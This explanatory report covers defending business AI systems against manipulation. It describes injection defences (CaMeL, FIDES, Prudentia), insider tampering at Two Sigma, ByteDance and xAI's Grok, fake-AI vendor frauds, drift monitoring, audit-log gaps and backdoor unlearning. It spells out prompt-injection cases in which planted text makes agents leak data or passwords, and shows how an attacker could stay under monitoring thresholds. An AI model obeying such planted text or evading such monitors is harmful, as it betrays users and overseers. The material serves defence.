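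Other researchers' tests of CaMeL show the same trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw itself completed 59. SecureClaw is a competing system, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL for the test, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. However, *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL stopped nearly every attack and completed few tasks.

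### Newer versions and first releases

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair. A company worried about injection would have a person approve every payment a basic agent makes, whereas FIDES needs approval only when an action fails a policy check. On this view, the right measure is how much an agent can do without asking a person for approval.

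With OpenAI's o3-mini, FIDES completed 50.1% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval, compared with 24.3% for a basic agent. The researchers' new system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by giving the planner information about the labels and policies so that it could avoid blocked actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

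Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If an email contains ten chores, one approval lets the agent carry out all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but if the user misses an instruction hidden among the chores, the approval covers that instruction too.

A system with several agents also needs protection between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one from three agents that each ran CaMeL, but text planted in a database still caused the system to send job applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents treated the text as data, but the coordinating agent then included it in a written request to the third, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data separately. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each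 agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% is small, but the database attack shows that CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not extend to a group. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

Companies can now try FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental part of the company's toolkit for building agents. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports, as Cline's agent did. One report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post them publicly. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so marks its context as private, so the software blocks the post.

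If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the release treats it as trusted and public, which is a risky default. If an engineer at the lender connected a new mailbox without labels, the agent would be unprotected against anything that arrived there, and no error message would appear. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead.

### Whether people read what they approve

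The Rule of Two and FIDES both let a person approve an action that the agent may not take alone. Prudentia's tests assume that people will reject every malicious request, so they don't measure how often people do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of a coding agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone proves little. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the software replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the lender's employees did no better than that, they would approve about 19 of every 20 malicious requests.

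Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less at stake than employees who protect their own customers, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. But the artificial setting doesn't explain why they got worse as requests piled up. The automated check relies on a model's judgement, so it can reduce the number of bad actions but, unlike a fixed policy, can't guarantee to stop them.

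People may pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. The same users who refused 3% of single requests rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. They may have disliked the plans, but the gap suggests they were reading them.

This is a reason for the lender to let policies settle routine cases and ask employees about a few unusual ones. The approval screen should also give employees enough information to judge the request. "Send email?" is easy to approve without thinking, so it would be better to show that the accountant's address appears only in today's message and that he has never received this customer's data before. Ordinary software should build that screen from the labels, because a deceived model might write a reassuring explanation. The employee could then call the customer on the number already on file.

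### False facts and permitted actions

These designs control where data goes and which actions it can trigger, but they don't check whether the data is true. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which tests a newer system of this kind, describes a similar case. A user asked the agent to book a certain hotel whose reviews contained a planted recommendation for a rival. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the recommendation. The policy allowed this, since anyone may read public reviews. A user who was still choosing a hotel might have followed the planted advice.

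False data can also change what an agent does. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks using false data instead of instructions succeeded 23.1% of the time against an agent defended by CaMeL and 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent.

At the lender, a customer could attach a forged bank letter saying that she paid an $80 fee twice. If the rules let the agent rely on such letters, it will refund $80 to her account, within its limit and without breaking any policy. The lender could require the agent to base refunds on the lender's payment records, which would show a single payment. But trusted sources, including those records, can also be wrong. For example, an outdated hardship policy from the compliance team would have the same trusted label as the current one.

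Small leaks are also possible because FIDES controls the data an agent sends but not what outsiders can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent passes a ticket to a person only when the customer has missed a payment, anyone who sees the handover learns that the customer missed one.

FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia also assume that the user, the planner model and the tools are trustworthy. A backdoored planner or a tampered connector could defeat them. An employee could too, by asking the agent for a customer's records that he has permission to see, because the software would treat the request as trusted whatever he meant to do with the data.

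## Insiders and vendors who exploit what others cannot see

Some people can manipulate a company's AI system without deceiving it, because their job already lets them change it. Suppose the lender pays its data scientist a bonus for sending fewer honest applicants to investigators. He could quietly raise the referral threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. Referrals would fall at once, but the extra fraud would take months to show up as missed payments, and by then he would have his bonus. A supplier has a similar advantage when the lender can't look inside the product it buys.

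### How one setting can copy other models' forecasts

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, trades for its clients using forecasts from computer models that its employees build. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accuses one employee, Jian Wu, of secretly manipulating at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu claimed his models produced unique forecasts, but his changes made them largely repeat what other Two Sigma models already predicted.

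Federal prosecutors in Manhattan allege in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu changed his models' parameters after the firm had approved and released the models. Parameters are the numerical settings that control how a model behaves.

A simplified example shows how much one setting can do. Suppose the firm's existing models together predict that a share will rise by E. A new model's raw forecast is E + U, where U is what it has found that the others missed. To avoid counting E twice, the firm uses the forecast

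F = (E + U) − λE,

where λ is a parameter. With λ = 1, the new model contributes only U. If E is 2% and U is 0.5%, the firm adds the two and expects a rise of 2.5%. If someone changes λ to 0, the new model contributes 2.5% and the total becomes 4.5%. A firm that buys in proportion to its forecasts would then buy 80% more of the share than it intended. The new model would also get credit for profits that the old models were already earning, and so would the person who built it.

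Two Sigma's real models are far more complicated, but the SEC alleges both effects. It says the firm traded securities in amounts and concentrations that differed from its intended strategies, and that Wu collected millions of dollars in incentive pay. Prosecutors put his inflated year-end pay at about $23 million. They also accuse him of testing his models on data that misrepresented how the models would perform after release, which would have undermined the firm's approval of them too.

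### Four years with a known weakness

The SEC had already settled with Two Sigma in January 2025. In its order, the SEC found that employees had recognised by March 2019 that too many people could change the parameters of live models, and that the firm did not fix this until August 2023. Wu allegedly began making his changes more than two years after employees recognised the weakness.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties to settle charges over the weakness, its supervision of the employee and its treatment of potential whistleblowers. The SEC objected to agreements that required departing employees to declare they had not complained to any government agency. Such a clause could discourage the few people who know how the models work from reporting a problem. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings.

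Some clients lost at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. The SEC's order found that other clients ended up with over $400 million more in total than they otherwise would have. On those figures, the clients as a group came out ahead, so nobody would have spotted the problem from the firm's overall results.

The warning came in 2023, when employees noticed that Wu's models correlated more closely with others than they expected, Stempel reports for Reuters. In the example above, suppose E and U are independent and E typically varies twice as much as U. Changing λ from 1 to 0 raises the correlation between the new model and the old ones from zero to 2/√5, or about 0.89. A program could check this correlation every day. But a more patient employee could change λ to only 0.8, which would raise the correlation to about 0.37 and might pass for chance.

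When the firm began to investigate, Wu allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones. Caixin Global (2025) reports that he admitted in August 2023 to changing models without approval. In his own filing, quoted by Bloomberg (2025), Wu called the firm's controls inadequate and blamed a feud between its two founders. The SEC's order supports his claim about the controls, though weak controls would not excuse secret changes.

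The September 2025 cases against Wu are allegations, unlike the findings in the January settlement. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. They described him as a fugitive, and West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that they want to seize his Manhattan apartment. A US federal court can't begin a criminal trial without the defendant, so the charges may never reach a jury. In a separate civil case, the SEC is seeking repayment, a penalty and a bar on his working with investment advisers.

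### An intern at ByteDance and a 3 a.m. edit at xAI

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project. It said it had dismissed him in August and that his interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models. The company said online reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated, though it later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). In a notice to staff, ByteDance accused him of writing and altering code to attack his own team's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

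That is one side's account of a dispute. If it is accurate, ByteDance lacked a control to keep colleagues' work separate, since an intern should not be able to alter code that other people's training jobs run. The company made its public statement after rumours spread on Chinese social media and did not explain how colleagues had traced the damage to him.

The change at xAI was discovered much faster. The company's chatbot, Grok, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, and users noticed the same day. xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompts.

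xAI had a rule that required review, but nothing in its software enforced it. The company had also had a warning in February, when a co-founder blamed an employee for an unapproved edit that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users had discovered that edit too, by getting Grok to reveal its instructions.

After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent unreviewed edits, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders read the official version and object to it, but they still can't confirm that Grok is running that version. As before, they could detect a secret edit only from odd answers.

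### Human workers behind an "AI" shopping app

A vendor can exploit the same opacity without altering a model. Nate, a New York start-up, offered an app that would complete a purchase on any retailer's website with one tap. In its complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI made these purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed nearly all the early orders by hand.

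An investor who made a test purchase could see that the app had bought the goods, but not who had filled in the form. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' later orders promptly.

One investor did ask how often a person had to step in. In February 2020 Saniger answered with success rates of 93% to 97%, or above 99% for the customers and websites Nate was targeting. He told the investor to leave aside failures with other causes, such as declined cards and out-of-stock products. This exclusion, though it sounds reasonable, let him give a figure that nobody outside the company could reconstruct from failed orders.

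Most of Nate's employees couldn't see the true automation rate either. Prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed it, on the grounds that the data was a trade secret. In June 2021 an employee told him that the rate was "essentially zero", according to the SEC. He sold $3 million of his own shares that month. Nate began using simple bots for some orders that autumn, but they worked only on websites that engineers had prepared them for.

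In June 2022 the technology news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars. Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with one count each of securities fraud and wire fraud. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he entered the plea in December and that his $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain. He is presumed innocent, and the details above remain allegations.

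A business that bought such a product would face risks of its own. If the lender paid for an "automated" document checker that worked like this, strangers in another country would be reading applicants' payslips. Loan approvals would also slow whenever the call centre was short of staff, and no test of the software would reveal that weakness.

Hidden labour occurs at listed companies as well as start-ups. The SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants a voice system for drive-through orders, had claimed to remove the need for human order-takers, although people had to step in on most orders. Presto consented to the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, compares such cases with Theranos, which raised more than $700 million on claims about a blood analyser, and observes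 that the SEC is applying familiar legal theories to a new kind of company.

### Two convictions in 2026

Juries have recently reached verdicts in two cases where the technology was mostly a sales pitch. Faridi (2026) reports in *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud* that a federal jury convicted Brent Kovar in August after a nine-day trial. His company, Profit Connect, took about $24 million from at least 400 investors between 2017 and 2021. Kovar told them that AI software on a supercomputer was making money from cryptocurrency.

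CryptoPotato's *280 Years in Prison Looms for Las Vegas Businessman in Crypto Case* reports that the businessman promised fixed returns of 15% to 30% a year and a full money-back guarantee. He ran a Ponzi scheme, paying some investors with other investors' money. The court has set his sentencing for 30 November. The article also describes the conviction of Japheth Dillman, whose fund took nearly $1 million from more than 20 people for an automated trading tool that he knew did not work.

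These verdicts are stronger evidence of fraud than the charges against Saniger, but they concern a cruder scheme. An investor could have doubted Kovar without understanding AI, because no honest business can guarantee a return of 30% a year. Nate's claim was harder to dismiss because customers did receive what they ordered through its app.

### Noisy results, shared access and pay

The insiders and vendors in these cases had an advantage when bad results also had innocent explanations. Investment returns are the extreme example. Suppose tampering costs a fund 2 percentage points a year, and its annual return typically varies by 10 points anyway. The average over T years then has an uncertainty of about 10/√T points. For the shortfall to be twice that uncertainty, a common standard of evidence, the fund needs

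2 = 2 × 10/√T, so T = 100 years.

Clients who looked only at their returns would have had almost no chance of noticing. AI training is less noisy, but runs still fail because of faulty chips or badly chosen settings, so sabotage can be mistaken for an ordinary failure. Grok's answers also vary, but they do not normally turn to South African politics in a conversation about sport, so people noticed that change within hours.

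Shared write access also helped the insiders at Two Sigma and probably at ByteDance. Companies often grant it because researchers work faster when they can adjust a model without waiting for approval. This access is harmless on a private copy but dangerous on the version that handles clients' money or colleagues' work.

Money explains some of the cases but not all. Wu's bonus allegedly depended on how valuable his models seemed, and Saniger could sell shares while investors believed in the AI. But ByteDance blamed its case on resentment over resources, and xAI did not explain why anyone edited Grok's prompt. A company that watched only highly paid modellers would have missed both cases.

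Where pay does matter, its timing affects how much a company can recover. Two Sigma cancelled $8 million of Wu's performance grants for 2021 and 2022, about 31% of the total, but had not recovered the other $17.8 million, which was in cash bonuses, according to Stempel. Holding back more of a bonus until a model has run for several years would reduce the reward for tampering, although good modellers might prefer an employer that pays sooner.

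### Making a second person approve each change

Two-person approval works only if software enforces it. At the lender, the data scientist could propose a new referral threshold, but the live system would accept it only after a colleague had signed it. Neither of them would be able to edit the live settings directly. For urgent repairs, the lender could let one person make a change that expires after 24 hours and immediately alerts the head of risk.

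This would probably have stopped the edit to Grok's prompt, because a reviewer can read a sentence about a political subject and ask why it is there. A parameter change from 1 to 0 is harder to judge. If a reviewer had a 20% chance of questioning each of the 14 altered models at Two Sigma, and each review were independent, the chance of questioning at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. But the reviews wouldn't be independent, because a reviewer who trusts a successful colleague once will tend to trust him again. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, people became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they received more requests. A reviewer who signs dozens of parameter changes a week may likewise become less likely to question them.

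Two-person approval also fails if the two collude or if one is the other's boss. The lender should let the risk team choose the reviewer.

### Keeping versions of parameters and prompts

Many companies track every edit to their code but keep thresholds, parameters and prompts in a database or settings page where a new value replaces the old one. Versioning these settings keeps both values and records who made each change, when and why. The live system can also calculate a hash of its settings each time it starts and stop before running if the hash doesn't match that of the approved version.

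The hash check would block the kind of secret change after release that prosecutors describe at Two Sigma. The stored history would help counter the alleged cover-up, because a second edit would add to the record instead of erasing the first. Both protections assume that the modellers can't alter the history or the checking program. Gaps in audit logs can also defeat them.

Versioning helps most when a person can understand the difference between two versions, as with a threshold or a prompt. It helps less with the lender's fraud model, whose 800 trees all change at every retraining. For that model, the lender should version the training data and code, so that somebody else can repeat the training and check whether it produces the same model.

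### Having someone else test the model

Independent validation means that someone who did not build a model, and whose pay doesn't depend on it, tests whether it does what its builder claims. The choice of test data matters most. If a modeller tries 20 worthless models on the same past data, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The modeller can then present only that one. A validator who tests it on data the modeller has never seen has only a 5% chance of being fooled.

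This would have made it harder for Wu to use misleading test data, if he did so. But a validator who tests a model only before release would have missed the later changes, so testing has to continue on the live version. For Two Sigma, the most useful test would have been the one that eventually exposed the problem, a comparison between models.

The lender could rerun 5,000 old applications through the live fraud system every night and compare the decisions with those of the approved version. If the data scientist had raised the threshold to 0.8, every application that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 would change from "refer" to "pass" in the first run. The test takes minutes, and the lender wouldn't have to guess what he might have done. It would miss a rule that affects only one unusual applicant, just as ordinary tests miss a rare trigger.

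Validation is expensive for a small company because it needs a second person who understands the model. With 400 employees, the lender might have only three data scientists, who may be too close to review each other's work independently. It could hire an outside firm once a year and use software for the nightly comparison.

### Rights to inspect a vendor's product

None of these controls covers a supplier's internal operations, so a customer has to put its rights in the contract. The lender could require access to raw processing logs, a list of subcontractors, notice of any human involvement, and permission to run unannounced tests. If the supplier objects that its methods are trade secrets, it can still disclose how many orders people complete by hand without revealing those methods, and an outside specialist can examine them under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether the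 supplier's claims are true.

Asking questions would not have been enough at Nate, because the founder, Saniger, allegedly gave false answers. A better test would have placed many orders at once from accounts that nobody could connect with an investor. Saniger allegedly told one investor that an order took 10 seconds on average. If a worker needs three minutes per order, 200 simultaneous orders require 10 hours of work, and no call centre working at that speed could finish them in 10 seconds. Similar results at different hours would have been further evidence of automation, though fast, simple bots could also have passed the test on familiar websites.

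The lender may be too small to get all of these rights from a supplier, but it can still refuse to pay a year in advance and run its own timed tests during a trial period. It should act on what it finds while the supplier is still in business, because a right to compensation is worth little once the supplier has closed with no money left.

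## Detecting and investigating manipulation

Suppose the lender's fraud losses rise from $200,000 to $260,000 in one quarter. A new advertising campaign may have attracted different applicants, or the credit bureau may have started reporting monthly instead of annual income. Someone may also have poisoned the fraud model. In each case, the lender first sees the model making more mistakes.

### Why tampering looks like ordinary error

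Any model's accuracy can drift as conditions change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring research, separates natural drift, such as a change in customers' behaviour, from unnatural drift, such as a mismatched data format. Both can happen without an attacker, so a company that treated every fall in accuracy as an attack would waste most of its investigations.

A drift alarm is weak evidence of tampering. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a drift detector, which raises an alarm when errors become more frequent, on poisoned models for networks of internet-connected devices. Only a small share of the alarms coincided with the poisoning.

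Language models add their own variation. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, that an AI system may behave differently when it receives the same input twice. One strange answer may therefore be chance rather than a sign of manipulation. A poisoned model may also answer every test question normally if none contains its trigger.

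The cause becomes harder to trace over time. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that poisoning may happen weeks or months before anyone notices odd behaviour. By then a lender, for example, may have changed its prices, advertising and the credit bureau it uses.

Attackers usually want to gain something, which gives an investigator one way to tell the causes apart. If most of the extra frauds share a broker or a bank account, the lender has a lead but not proof, because a fraud ring that found a weak spot in an untouched model would leave the same pattern.

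### What monitoring can compare

The lender can start by checking the inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines feature drift as a change in P(X), where X is the data the model sees, and concept drift as a change in P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome. If more applicants are self-employed this quarter, P(X) has changed. P(Y | X) has changed if self-employed applicants with the same details now commit fraud more often, but the lender learns this only after loans go bad.

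One common test for a change in inputs, listed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of records with a value of x or less. If 30% of applicants stated an income of $40,000 or less last quarter and 42% do now, D is at least 0.12. With samples of 2,000 applications from each quarter, chance alone pushes D above 0.043 only about 5% of the time, so this change is almost certainly real.

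But the fraud model reads 200 fields, so at that limit about ten of them would raise an alarm every quarter even if nothing had changed. Raising the limit to 0.067 would reduce this to about one false alarm in 20 quarters, but an attacker who planted 100 of the 2,000 applications could move D by at most 0.05 and would stay below the new limit.

The nightly rerun of old applications checks the fraud model's outputs. The lender can test the document assistant with a fixed set of questions, but its answers vary, so the set must be large enough to separate a real decline from chance. If the assistant normally gets 95% right, its score on 20 questions typically varies by about 5 percentage points, so a drop to 90% one night means little. On 500 questions, the score varies by about 1 point, so the lender should investigate the same drop.

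Overall results can hide a targeted attack. Suppose the fraud model normally catches 800 of 1,000 fraudulent applications a year, and someone makes it pass all ten fraudulent applications that name a certain employer. The total falls by about eight, from 80% to 79.2%, which is within normal variation. But the model now catches none of that employer's ten, and the odds of that happening by chance are about one in 10 million. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* recommends breaking results down this way because failures often affect only a small part of the data. Very small groups still produce false alarms. Among employers with only two fraudulent applications each, the model would miss both by chance for about four in every 100, and those employers would look suspicious.

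Version records help explain any differences these comparisons reveal. If the only change in the week before the losses began was the credit bureau's new format, the lender should look there first. If nobody recorded a change but the model file's hash has changed, someone bypassed the approval process. Drift cannot alter a file, so a changed hash is much better evidence of tampering than a fall in accuracy.

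### The records behind one decision

Monitoring can show that something has changed, but an investigator also has to explain individual decisions. In the memory-poisoning example, an investigator who read only the ticket would not learn that an old note had caused the $80 refund to go to a thief.

According to Microsoft's documentation, when a customer has auditing turned on, the audit record for Copilot assistants identifies each message but does not contain its text. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found the full response in a separate compliance record in the user's mailbox. The table compares the main fields in Copilot's audit record with what the lender would need to investigate its refund.

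| Record | What it would show about the refund | In Copilot's audit record by default |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The email and instructions the model received | Message identifiers only |
| Retrieved documents | The policies the agent read | Names and locations of files, emails and other items |
| Memory | The note that supplied the thief's account | Not among the common fields |
| Model version | Whether the supplier had changed the model | Model name, version and provider |
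| Tool calls | The refund request, with its account and amount | Enabled plugins, and actions such as reading or modifying an item |
| Permissions | Whose authority the agent used | The user, and details of any policy that blocked access |

The lender should keep the passages the model received, not just the file's name, because someone may have edited the file since then.

Microsoft can also log the use of other companies' AI applications, but customers have to turn this on and pay for it, and the records are kept for 180 days. The lender built its own support agent on a rented model, so its log contains only what the lender's engineers chose to record. Rao and colleagues heard from practitioners who struggled to combine logs from different parts of a system. Putting the ticket number on every entry would let an investigator match the email, the stored note and the refund.

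With complete records, the investigator can test a suspected cause. She could run the ticket through an isolated copy of the agent 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the refund goes to the thief's account in 96 runs with the note and in none without it, the note almost certainly caused the error. This works only if the supplier still offers the same model version.

Detailed logs accumulate customers' private messages, so the lender has to limit who can read them and decide how long to keep them. Each deletion, however, may remove evidence of an attack the lender has not yet discovered.

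### The gap in Copilot's audit log

In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security-training company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file in an answer without recording in the audit log that it had read the file. He reported the flaw on 4 July, and Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August.

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but said it had no plans to tell customers. Microsoft also declined to give the flaw a CVE number, which would have listed it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, partly because customers would receive the fix automatically. Microsoft's reasons come only from Korman's account, which is also the only report behind AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had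 disclosed the problem a year earlier, and heise's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft had known about it for months.

The automatic fix is a reasonable argument that customers didn't need a notice to protect future records, but it doesn't repair older ones. Suppose a company suspects that an employee who left in July 2025 copied customer files. If it doesn't know about the flaw, it may treat an empty log as evidence of his innocence, when it could have looked for other evidence and warned later investigators that records from before 18 August 2025 may be incomplete. Without a notice from Microsoft, a customer would have learned of the flaw only by coming across the news.

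Nobody has published a count of the missing entries. Korman noticed the flaw by accident while testing his own company's software, so he thinks ordinary use could also have left gaps. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repaired product and found the expected files in both the audit record and the mailbox records. Because this test came after the fix, it does not show whether the mailbox records could fill the earlier gaps.

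### Explanations that disagree

Software can estimate how much each field contributed to a score, but two methods may give different results for the same decision. For example, if a fraud model adds 3 points when an applicant's phone number or device appears in an earlier fraud, and both appear, the two methods may attribute those points differently.

One method removes each field in turn and recalculates the score. Removing only the phone number doesn't change the score, because the device still adds the 3 points. Removing only the device doesn't change it either, so both fields get a contribution of zero. Another popular method, Shapley values, adds the fields one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. The phone number adds 3 points if it comes before the device and none if it comes after, so it gets 1.5, as does the device.

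Both calculations are correct, but an investigator who saw only the first might ignore the two fields that caused the referral. In 2022 Krishna, Han and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagreed on real models and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. A dishonest developer can also design a model so that its explanations mislead.

The lender can still use explanations to decide where to look. It should then change the suspected fields, separately and together, and check whether the decision changes.

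### What outside auditors need to see

An outside auditor has less reason than a supplier to overlook a problem but often has less access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors can't examine a model thoroughly if they can only send it inputs and read the outputs. With access to the model's weights, they can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal.

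Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, code and internal test results. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise that supports this, in which several teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One team's failure is thin evidence, but the result makes sense because someone with the data can search it for odd material.

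Suppliers worry that an auditor could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with secure facilities, restricted interfaces and legal agreements. Even full access cannot guarantee that a model is clean, because some backdoors are provably undetectable.

The lender can give an auditor full access to its own fraud model, but only to the inputs and outputs of the model it rents. Any audit report should therefore state what access the auditor had, because finding no backdoor is much weaker evidence if the auditor never saw the weights or training data.

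### How long breaches take to find

The Ponemon Institute conducts an annual study of data breaches, which IBM (2026) sponsors and analyses. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The study is based on interviews, and organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The total, 247 days, rose for the first time in five years, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

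By day 183, a log that deletes entries after 180 days would already have lost the start of the breach.

The average breach cost $4.99 million. Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. SecureWorld attributes nearly all of this $1.33 million difference to speed, but large breaches probably take longer to contain and would cost more anyway. Finding a breach sooner might therefore save much less than $1.33 million.

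Baker Donelson reports that 21% of breaches involved AI systems, their training data or their infrastructure, up from 13% a year earlier. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations that suffered such breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. Many companies should therefore probably fix their passwords and permissions before they buy a backdoor scanner.

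IBM puts the average cost of a prompt-injection incident at $5.89 million. But 21% of 602 organisations is only about 126, and fewer still must have had this kind of incident, so a few expensive cases could have raised the average. IBM also sells security products. The study's biggest limitation for this subject is that it includes only discovered breaches. Poisoning a model involves no ransom note, and the model may never appear on a list of stolen files, so the poisoning could easily take longer than 183 days to find.

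### Responding without destroying the evidence

Suppose the lender finds that its payment model no longer blocks prepaid-card fraud and suspects that someone planted the 1,000 harmless payments from the earlier example. It should first isolate the model by sending prepaid-card payments to investigators and cancelling the next retraining. If it suspects an agent instead, it should also revoke the agent's login and replace every password the agent could read. Cline's developers failed to replace one password, and the attacker used it eight days later.

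The next step is to preserve evidence. Before anyone repairs anything, engineers should copy the model, its training data, its settings and the logs, and record a hash of each copy. For an agent, they should also copy the prompts, the document index and the stored notes, because an employee who corrects a false note may erase the only trace of the attack. The lender should also ask its supplier to keep its records. The Legal 500 warns that a supplier's contract may not require it to help with an investigation, so the lender needs to agree on this help with the supplier before an incident.

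The lender can then restore a version from before the tampering. If it has kept 16 quarterly models, engineers can find that version by testing one from the middle on known prepaid-card frauds, seeing which half contains the change, and repeating the test on that half. Four tests are enough if the fault persisted once it appeared. The older model will miss newer kinds of fraud, so it is only a temporary replacement. Restoring an agent's model would leave any false documents and notes in place, so the lender would have to restore earlier copies of those separately.

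After that, engineers use the provenance records to remove the bad data, then retrain the model. If the fault is in a rented model, the lender may have to change suppliers.

Finally, the lender should review the decisions the bad model made. At 1,500 payments a day, three months of tampering would affect up to 135,000 payments. The lender can run these through the clean model and send investigators only the decisions that change. If 0.4% change, that is 540 payments, or 90 hours of work at ten minutes each. The review should include refusals as well as missed frauds, since customers who were wrongly refused have no way of knowing the model was faulty.

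The Legal 500 recommends rehearsing such a response and including people who understand machine learning as well as conventional investigators. A rehearsal would show the lender, for example, whether anyone can find last year's model.

### Why deleting a record does not undo its effect

If the lender deletes the 1,000 planted payments from its database, the existing model will still estimate a 2% fraud rate for prepaid cards. The estimate returns to 4% only when the lender recalculates it, which is easy in a model this simple. The lender subtracts 1,000 from the number of payments and divides again.

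A language model has no such count to correct. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights w by the rule

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ, xₜ),

where xₜ is the text used at step t, L measures the model's error on it and η sets the size of the step. Engineers can't undo a planted document by reversing its own step, because every later step started from weights that the document had already changed.

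Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces the idea to 2015 and explains that the ideal result is a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without that data. Much of the early interest came from privacy law, which lets people ask companies to erase their data. Training separate models on separate partitions of the data reduces the computation needed for exact removal, because a company has to retrain only the models that used the deleted records. Other methods adjust the trained model's weights and only approximate the ideal result.

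Machine unlearning methods don't work equally well against every attack. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on an image classifier and gave them an exact list of the poisoned training images. Results still varied widely with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy when 2,500 images had false labels, but not when 5,000 did.

In a real attack, the company may find only some of the poisoned data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods quickly get worse when engineers have identified less than 80% of it. Retraining from scratch has the same problem. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that any poisoned data left in the training set can put the backdoor into the new model.

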